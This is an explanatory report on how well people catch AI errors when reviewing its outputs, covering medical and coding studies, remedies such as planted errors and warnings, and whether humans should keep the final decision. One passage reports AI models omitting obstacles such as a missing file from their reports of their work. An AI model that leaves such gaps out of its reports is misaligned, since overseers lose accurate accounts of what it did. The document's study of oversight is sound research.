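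Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a larger experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods, with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results of 10 patients and rated their concern that each patient would soon need emergency care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100% on the study's measure. Some participants also saw AI notes on the patient's data. These notes did not support the wrong predictions, but they had little influence, and participants mostly followed the prediction, which was shown as a solid red bar.

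### Is the trouble AI, or wrong advice from anyone?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that such trials show the effect of wrong information from any source. A radiologist might have followed the same bad ratings from a senior colleague. Testing this objection requires an experiment that keeps the error the same and changes only who supposedly made it.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) report an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 that was attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could easily work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, so the 5 was either three points too harsh or three points too lenient. The teachers then gave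 their own grade.

| Original grade | Error before review | Average error after review, "colleague" | Average error after review, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 3 points | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 3 points | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

In the harsh version, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) higher under the AI label than under the colleague label, after adjustment for differences between the teachers (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 points (14%). In the lenient version, the small difference between the labels was not statistically significant.

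Some accounts of the study claim more than its data support. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* states that the label substantially reduced the likelihood of correction, and that younger, highly qualified and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But the study mainly measured how far final grades were from the fair grade, not how many teachers made a correction. Goulas and colleagues also advise caution in comparing groups of teachers, because some confidence intervals overlap.

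This test mostly supports the objection. When the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, 46% of the error remained after review, compared with 53% when it was labeled as an AI's. Most of the failure to correct the error therefore had nothing to do with AI. But the objection doesn't explain all of it, since reviewers corrected harsh grades less when they carried the AI label.

It is not clear why only harsh AI grades had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity made the AI seem competent and accountable, but their evidence is weak. They asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had chosen a grade, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions.

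Two other experiments with switched labels support the objection more clearly. In one, by Gaube and colleagues, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert, according to Sánchez. In the other, Singh and colleagues asked 385 software developers whether to accept a proposed code change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling the change as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect.

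Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be largely right about the cause, but this doesn't make human review a better safeguard. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch an AI system's errors needs to know how many they catch, even if a colleague would mislead them just as easily. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning physicians to be suspicious of AI would address only a small part of the problem.

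### What happens in everyday practice

Hospital records look more reassuring. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a study of 32,501 chest scans at Northwell Health, a US hospital group. Radiologists and software from the company Aidoc both examined the scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and their findings agreed on 97.8% of them. The radiologist was right in 85.6% of the cases where only the software reported a clot, and in 89.8% of the cases where only the radiologist did.

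That makes about 715 disagreements. The radiologists were right in roughly 625 of them and wrong in roughly 90. If each disagreement counts as an override, they wrongly overrode about 0.3% of the software's correct answers, compared with 2% for the reviewer in the worked example.

The study doesn't give a catch rate, however, because a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed counts as an agreement. If there were another 625 errors that the radiologists had accepted, they would have caught only half of the software's mistakes but would still have been right in nearly nine of every ten disagreements.

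*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a similar tool through several years of use at another US health system, covering 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have started to defer to it. Either could explain the drop, and the records don't include an independent diagnosis for each scan that could distinguish between them.

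Follow-up scans provide only a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had disagreed with the AI and diagnosed a clot, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

Some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some were rejecting too many or others too few. Radiologists who opened a moderate share of the AI's alerts agreed with its positive findings 91% of the time, compared with 81% for both those who opened few alerts and those who opened many. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who opened few alerts were bypassing the AI, while those who opened many were examining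 its findings critically. Two reviewers who override the AI equally often may therefore differ greatly in how carefully they check its findings.

Sánchez gives further reasons not to judge reviewers by how often they override. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers accept the model's outputs uncritically, but it may also mean that the model is accurate, the cases are easy or the workflow gives reviewers no chance to disagree. A high rate may come from reviewers who dismiss alerts because they are tired of them.

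Reviewers can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both can go wrong on the same difficult scan.

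Software reviewers claim to be wary. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review proposed code changes from people and from AI.

| Survey answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Initially trust AI-written changes less than human-written ones | 64.9% |
| Require more evidence for AI-written changes | 61.1% |
| Would block a human-written change if doubts remained | 19.4% |
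| Would block an AI-written change if doubts remained | 43.9% |

These are self-reports, and nobody checked whether the stricter reviewers caught more bugs. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers reviewed actual code changes, and the AI label made no detectable difference to what they accepted. A reviewer may sincerely hold AI code to a higher standard and still approve a plausible-looking mistake.

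### Why catch rates vary so much

How often a system errs matters because people have good reason to defer to one that is usually right. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 96% of the time, while a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 224 times, with the AI right in 192 of those cases and the reviewer in 32. A reviewer who knew this, and had no unusually strong evidence about a particular case, would do best to accept the AI's answer every time, and would therefore catch none of its 40 errors.

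If the AI were right only 70% of the time, as on the 40 test mammograms, the same reviewer would be right in 240 of 380 disagreements and should usually stand firm. The radiologists could not have known this, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. With a product that is wrong 2% of the time, a radiologist would see about 49 correct suggestions for every wrong one, so catch rates in practice could be even lower. They could also be higher, if the errors researchers choose are more misleading than a real system's. Either way, fewer mistakes would get through. If reviewers caught 20% of errors, they would miss 240 in 1,000 outputs from a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and 16 from one that is wrong 2% of the time.

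Expertise helps when reviewers can form their own answer to compare with the AI's. Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong ratings as inexperienced ones. But Digital Health Insights reports a study led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors were no better than lay people at detecting an AI's errors. The AI had classified patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it had no effect. Their training may have helped little because the evidence was a pattern in recovery rates, not a scan or a set of symptoms.

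Some errors are also much easier to check for than others. A physician approving a metformin renewal can look at the latest kidney result in seconds, but anyone reviewing the antibiotic dose for the toddler on dialysis has to redo the calculation. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation, which nobody has tested directly, for why AI has helped more with reading images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect a spot the software has marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

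Omissions are even harder to catch, since a reviewer has to search the whole image for something that may not be there. Some failures can't be seen in any single case. The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. According to Sánchez, routine use had not revealed this, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time.

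Even when checking is easy, reviewers don't always fully correct a mistake. The Greek teachers had a list that practically gave them the fair grade, but on average they corrected only about half of the error.

There is less evidence on the effect of time. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had more than 12 minutes for each case, so haste is unlikely to explain all of their mistakes. Goulas and colleagues did not test time pressure, but they note that it could make people rely more on AI or more on their own judgment. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' records, the average radiologist went from 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while the time from a physician's order to the diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours and patient mortality hardly changed. There is no sign here that the extra work harmed patients. But those hours include waiting for the scan and for a free radiologist, so they are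 a poor measure of how long anyone spent looking at the images.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's catch rate may also fall over the years if people who always work with AI get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, by Budzyń and colleagues, on colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a physician examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen during the exam.

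The study covered 19 experienced physicians at four Polish centres. It compared examinations they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software came into routine use. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and an association remained after adjustment for other factors.

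Comparing two periods can't show that the software caused the fall. The patients may have differed, particularly if physicians had begun to choose which examinations to do with AI. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts. No comparable study exists for radiologists, pharmacists or programmers.

Patients may well be better off while the software is running. In a separate trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But physicians need unaided skill to find the growths that the software misses, and the Polish physicians' detection rate fell by 21% in relative terms. If the catch rate of the reviewer in the worked example fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 60% to about 47%. That is just below the break-even point of 48%, so the reviewer would add slightly more errors than they removed.

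## What helps a reviewer catch more mistakes?

A 20-hour course on AI did not stop physicians in Pakistan from following bad advice, so training alone is unlikely to keep catch rates high. Researchers have tried other remedies, such as having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer, adding warnings and explanations, and telling reviewers the right answer afterwards. Most of these trials are hard to interpret because they measured overall accuracy. When an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more closely will raise their overall accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

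### Who should answer first?

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw diagnoses from a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model, before writing their own. The other group wrote their diagnoses first, pasted them into the system along with the case, and could then revise them.

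| Who diagnosed the cases | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored about nine points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment. The 75% figure comes from the second group's first drafts, so some of that group's improvement may simply have come from taking another look.

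These scores don't show which order catches more errors. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians, so following it more closely would usually, though not always, have helped. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

When physicians answered first, their answers also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. The researchers later examined 58 of the AI's analyses, half from each group, covering two of the cases. The AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% for a comparable physician's diagnoses it had not received. Psychologists call the influence of an initial suggestion on a person's judgment "anchoring",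 and here a person's suggestion influenced the model's answer in a similar way.

A physician could easily mistake this kind of agreement for independent confirmation. Misleading cues can also make a model less accurate. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that models averaged 84.8% on text-only radiology questions with neutral prompts, 80.4% with prompts designed to anchor them, and 63.7% with prompts that invoked authority.

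A simple way to avoid reverse anchoring is for the hospital's software to send the case to the AI before anyone enters an opinion, store the reply, and reveal it only after the physician has committed to an answer. This keeps both opinions independent, although Everett and colleagues did not test this method.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In it, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers cut in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

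Some of these physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. It did not improve their performance. In the last stage, the AI was wrong every time, so a physician who answered correctly had caught its mistake. Those who formed their own view first caught the mistake 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

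That is limited evidence against relying on cognitive forcing. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and a 13-point gap between two small groups could be partly chance. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last stage. Forming a view first helps only if the view is good, and the contradictory cues may have made the physicians' own answers unreliable.

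A larger study gives more support to answering first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. People who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more, even the physicians.

So seeing the AI's answer first probably makes people follow it more, but none of these trials establishes that reviewers catch more errors when they answer first. Answering first may still be worthwhile for difficult, consequential cases, because it gives reviewers practice at working unaided and leaves a record that a hospital can use to see whether their skills are declining. It also takes longer. Everett and colleagues' physicians spent about a minute more per case when they answered first, or a minute and a half more after excluding those who hadn't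 followed the instructions. That extra time is easier to justify for a hard diagnosis than for a routine prescription renewal.

### Warnings about particular answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of warnings with 72 physicians who had some training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different families.

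The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, so such warnings might recover about half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, since a general accuracy figure doesn't indicate which recommendations are wrong. The 7.6-point difference also combines cases with and without errors, so some of it could come from physicians trusting good advice more. It also doesn't show how often a red light led a physician to reject a correct recommendation.

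The traffic light is a soft check by other models, which may share the first model's mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors with no light, 90% under a red light and 20% under a green one. If there are 40 errors, the number reviewers catch with the light depends on how many it marks red.

| Share of errors under a red light | Errors caught out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No light shown | 24 |
| 80% | About 30 |
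| 57% | About 24 |
| 50% | 22 |

In this example, a light that misses half the errors is worse than no light, because reviewers relax when it turns green. Other models may spot planted errors more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. A hospital should therefore test such a light on the system's own past errors before showing it to physicians.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

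In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, using a short description and at least one scan for each case. Some had no AI advice. The others saw either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

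| Form of advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped the radiologists judge whether the advice was sound. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis (last column), which is a reason to doubt this explanation. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

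Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, but it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong. They note that this second comparison excludes cases where the AI's help made more of a difference. The benefit over a bare diagnosis is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the main estimate of 7.2 points has a confidence interval that starts at 0.3.

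The experiment gives clearer evidence that lists can mislead reviewers. When the first diagnosis listed was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. This fits the earlier result that people shown a model's two most likely answers adopted 61% of its wrong ones. But in the radiology experiment, each form of advice was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, so a few unusually misleading cases could account for much of the difference.

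How much an explanation helps also depends on what the reader already knows. In the skin study, according to Columbia DBMI, explained advice raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, explained advice would improve laypeople's average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time, but they would still do worse on the cases that review is meant to catch. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than those physicians did.

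An experienced physician can test an AI's explanation against other knowledge, but a beginner may have little besides the explanation to judge by. A hospital that assigns junior staff to review AI output because their time is cheaper should expect explanations to mislead those reviewers more.

### Learning from feedback

Reviewers can learn when to trust an AI system if they find out which of its answers were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 74 earlier studies. For each result, they compared people working with AI to the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, and a negative number means the people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

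| Studies | No feedback | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Those with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. But among the studies with explanations, the contrast between feedback and no feedback was fairly strong. A likely reason is that feedback on the right answers lets people work out which kinds of explanation to believe. Without it, they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

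This evidence is only suggestive. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants feedback, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, and the pattern remained. They also found that the typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Such short experiments may underestimate what reviewers could do after months of working with the same system and learning from the results.

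Feedback works best when it is quick and clear. A physician who wrongly approves a metformin renewal may never hear about it, or may hear months later that the patient's health has declined for unknown reasons. Even clear evidence may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. It probably helps to tell the reviewer directly which renewal was wrong and which test result showed it.

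Reviewers may benefit most from learning where the system is weak. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon says that knowing when to let AI take a task is a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work. A radiologist who knows which conditions the software reads badly, for example, can concentrate on those.

### Why careful review gets harder to pay for

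Even a skilled reviewer has to make an effort, and that effort finds a mistake less often as errors become rarer. As a system improves, the pay needed to keep people checking it carefully rises sharply. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, both at the school, call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) formalize the reasoning in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The employer can see whether a final output is right, but not how hard the reviewer worked on it. A reviewer who approves everything is right whenever the AI is. Careful review earns more only through the few outputs it corrects, so the payment for each right output must be large enough to make correcting those few worth the effort of reviewing.

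Suppose a reviewer values the effort of carefully checking one output at 60 cents, and careful checking corrects 60% of errors without introducing new ones. Checking 1,000 outputs then takes $600 worth of effort. If 4% of the outputs are wrong, careful checking corrects 24 of them, so the reviewer must earn at least $25 ($600/24) for each right output to make the effort worthwhile.

| AI error rate | Errors corrected in 1,000 outputs | Minimum pay per right output | Total pay |
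|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | $25 | $24,600 |
| 1% | 6 | $100 | $99,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | $1,000 | About $1 million |

The totals are high because the employer also pays for every output the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More complicated payment rules may slow this growth, but no rule based only on the accuracy of the final outputs can stop it.

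An employer could instead pay only for corrections. In the example, the average cost would then stay at $600 per 1,000 outputs whatever the error rate. But someone would have to confirm that each correction was right. Also, at an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would check about 1,700 outputs, on average, before earning anything.

In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort. Real physicians also care about their patients and their licences, so the dollar figures shouldn't be taken literally. Still, there is some evidence that effort does fall. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with worse AI stayed more alert and critical.

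Deliberately using a worse system would be a strange remedy, since it would make more errors for reviewers to miss. Cachon suggests making inspection quicker. In the example, halving the effort would halve the required pay. Another option is AI whose weaknesses are easy to recognise. If the overall error rate were 4% and half of the errors fell in an identifiable tenth of the outputs, the error rate in that tenth would be 20%, and the minimum pay there would fall from $25 to $5. The minimum for the other outputs would rise to $45, so the employer might reasonably check only a sample of them.

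### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security handles the problem of rare errors differently. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Real weapons are extremely rare, so the planted images give screeners something to find and let the airport measure how well they search.

Yin and colleagues propose the same method for reviewing AI. The employer plants errors in a small share of outputs and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In the example, if 2% of outputs contain a planted error, a careful reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 planted errors in every 1,000 outputs. With a $50 bonus for each correction, the employer pays $600 in total, which covers the reviewer's $600 of effort. Neither the bonus nor the total cost depends on how often the AI itself is wrong, so the incentive doesn't disappear as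 the AI improves.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If every planted error is a dose ten times too high, reviewers may look only for that. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's outputs or reusing its past mistakes that people have since corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but an organisation needs a collection of them.

Their model leaves out false overrides. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error and might collect every bonus, while delaying hundreds of correct prescriptions. The employer should therefore also include outputs that experts have confirmed are correct, and reduce the bonus when a reviewer overrides one. The software must also remove each planted error before it can reach a patient, even if the reviewer approves it.

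Neely recommends planting errors mainly to measure reviewers' catch rate, arguing that an organisation that can't show its reviewers catching errors doesn't really have human oversight. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50–69%, but planting 100 errors takes 5,000 outputs if errors are planted in 2% of them.

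Yin and colleagues supported their proposal with mathematics and simulated reviewers, not a trial with real ones. When an error is planted, the employer already knows the right answer, so the reviewer can get feedback within seconds. Their model does not include this advantage.

### What the reviewer gets to see

Like an AI verifier, a human reviewer can't catch an error if the evidence against it is missing. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use easily accessible sources. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two source documents that participants could open on the same screen. Two thirds also saw a written explanation. Everyone had up to five minutes to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research.

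People reported relying on the source documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, the sources were links to outside pages, and only 10–28% of people followed them. Convenience may explain much of this difference, although the instructions also encouraged participants to assess the AI critically.

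Participants who had an explanation were less likely to open every document: 55–57% did, compared with 83% of those without one. This did not noticeably change how often they accepted wrong verdicts. Overall, participants accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time and right ones 73% of the time. All of them had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved their decisions. It does suggest that a reviewer with a fluent summary will read less of the underlying record.

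Reviewers also need to know what the AI could not do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

A similar omission could be dangerous in a prescription renewal. Suppose the system can't open a patient's laboratory file and recommends a renewal without reporting this. Its summary might look the same as one for a patient with normal results, so even a careful physician who reads only the summary would have no reason to object. The software around the model should keep its own log of which records the model requested and which failed to open, and show any failures next to the recommendation.

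Finally, a reviewer and an AI can help each other more if they have different information. In the Wharton discussion, the economist Alex Moehring argues that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist lacks, could sometimes make the pair more accurate.

### A review procedure

The procedure below combines these remedies for consequential outputs. Nobody has tested all the steps together.

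| Step | Evidence for it | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send the case to the AI before anyone enters an opinion, and hide the reply | Everett and colleagues: the AI's answers moved toward the physician's | A large effect, but in only two cases |
| 2. Have the reviewer record an answer from the source records | Columbia DBMI: people who see the AI first defer more; Neely: answering first did not help | Mixed |
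| 3. Reveal one AI answer with its reasoning, not a list | Spitzer and colleagues: radiologists often followed wrong answers at the top of a list | One experiment with few AI errors |
| 4. Put the source records and the log of failed steps on the same screen | Warren and colleagues: people open sources that are close at hand; OpenAI: models can omit obstacles | Good evidence that people use sources, but not that they catch more errors |
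| 5. Add a warning light if it flags enough of the system's real errors | Qazi and colleagues: warnings raised scores by 7.6 points | One randomised trial with planted errors |
| 6. Mix in planted errors and outputs known to be right, and give the result at once | Yin and colleagues: the incentive survives as AI improves; Berger and colleagues: feedback goes with better results | Theory, and comparisons between studies |

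A clinic that renews hundreds of metformin prescriptions a day could not do the second step for each one. It could use the full procedure for patients whose kidney results have changed and only the fourth and sixth steps for everyone else.

The results of the sixth step also show whether the review is worth continuing. In the worked example, review stops helping once the catch rate drops below 48%, so a hospital that measured a rate of 40% would do better to give its reviewers only the most doubtful cases.

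## Which decisions can an AI system make, and which should stay with a person?

A hospital could let the AI system decide alone instead of sending weak reviewers fewer cases. A large body of experiments gives this idea some support, though it may sound reckless when the output has serious consequences.

### The case against a human last word

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, so letting that one decide alone would have given better results on the measures the experiments used.

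The losses came on decisions where the AI was better than people, and there will be more of these as AI improves. Adding the AI helped where people were better.

These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of them used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Only 171 of those results include the AI's performance on its own. The table gives average differences, measured in standard deviations, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

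| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | – |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | – |

In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, whether people and an AI did better together than the AI alone depended on how good the people were at the task. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, and the participants came from the same pool. Without the AI, participants were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With its help, they were right on 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and on 90% of the birds, which was better than either the AI or the participants alone.

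In 1,000 cases of each task, the AI alone would make 270 errors. The people who identified birds reduced the total to 100, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The people who judged hotel reviews increased the total to 310. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

### How strong is that case?

The comparison puts the combination at a disadvantage because it picks the better performer, people or AI, after the results are in. If the two were equally good, luck would make one look better, and the combination would have to beat the lucky one. An organisation also has to find out which is better before choosing, although it could do that with a trial.

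The average loss isn't stable either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis has a different weakness, because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they called a sanity check.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) measures synergy as the gain over people working alone. It reports a gain when people and AI work on a problem together, which is consistent with both analyses. It also reports that when the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the problems where the AI was wrong. A reviewer who approves or rejects a recommendation is in much the same position.

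The experiments mostly tested one arrangement, in which the AI and the person each make the whole decision and the person chooses between them. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. The average effect in those three was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

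### Do the replies survive a more accurate AI?

The usual arguments for giving a person the final say don't depend on people being more accurate than the AI on average, so they are worth testing on the assumption that the AI makes fewer mistakes.

One defence of leaving a decision to a person, even when an AI system makes fewer errors, is that average accuracy hides rare, severe errors. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the AI makes 20 errors and a person makes 50, and that a minor error does 1 unit of harm and a severe error does 100. If four of the AI's errors are severe and only one of the person's is, the AI does 416 units of harm, nearly three times the person's 149. But if only one of the AI's errors is severe, its total falls to 119 and the defence fails. Whether the defence holds therefore depends on how many errors are severe, and counting them takes a large sample because they are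 rare. Even where it holds, if the decisions are prescriptions, a fixed limit on doses might prevent more harm than a person who reads all 1,000.

People may also have information that the system lacks. One example is the patient near the end of life who wanted no more infections treated, a wish that nobody had recorded. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that people excel at work that needs contextual understanding and emotional intelligence. This reason for human review still holds if the AI improves, but only for reviewers who know something that isn't in the file.

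It also suggests a rule for overrides. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers may overrule it only if they can name a relevant fact it didn't have. If they know such a fact in six of the ten, they correct six errors and should overturn very few correct answers. The rule would work badly in the bird experiment, where people contributed skill rather than extra facts.

A third defence is that someone must answer for the decision, however accurate the system is. But a clinic's director can answer for choosing the system, setting its limits and stopping it when it goes wrong, without approving each prescription. A physician who approves 500 renewals a day is easy to blame for a bad one but has little chance of preventing it. Accountability therefore requires a named person with the power to stop the system, but that person doesn't have to review every case.

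Finally, the people affected may be owed a human judgment. A woman who loses her housing benefit may want someone to listen to her explanation and respond to it, even if the refusal is correct. This reason would hold even if the AI made no mistakes, because it concerns how people treat her, not whether the answer is right. It is hard to say how far it extends, since few applicants would insist on a human judgment before accepting an approval, and few patients would choose a less accurate reading of a scan because a person did it. An appeal to someone who considers the case afresh and can change the result would often be enough, but a hurried approval of the AI's answer would not, even though a person technically made the final decision.

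So these defences justify keeping people in control of many decisions, but none of them requires a person to check every output.

### Breast screening as a middle arrangement

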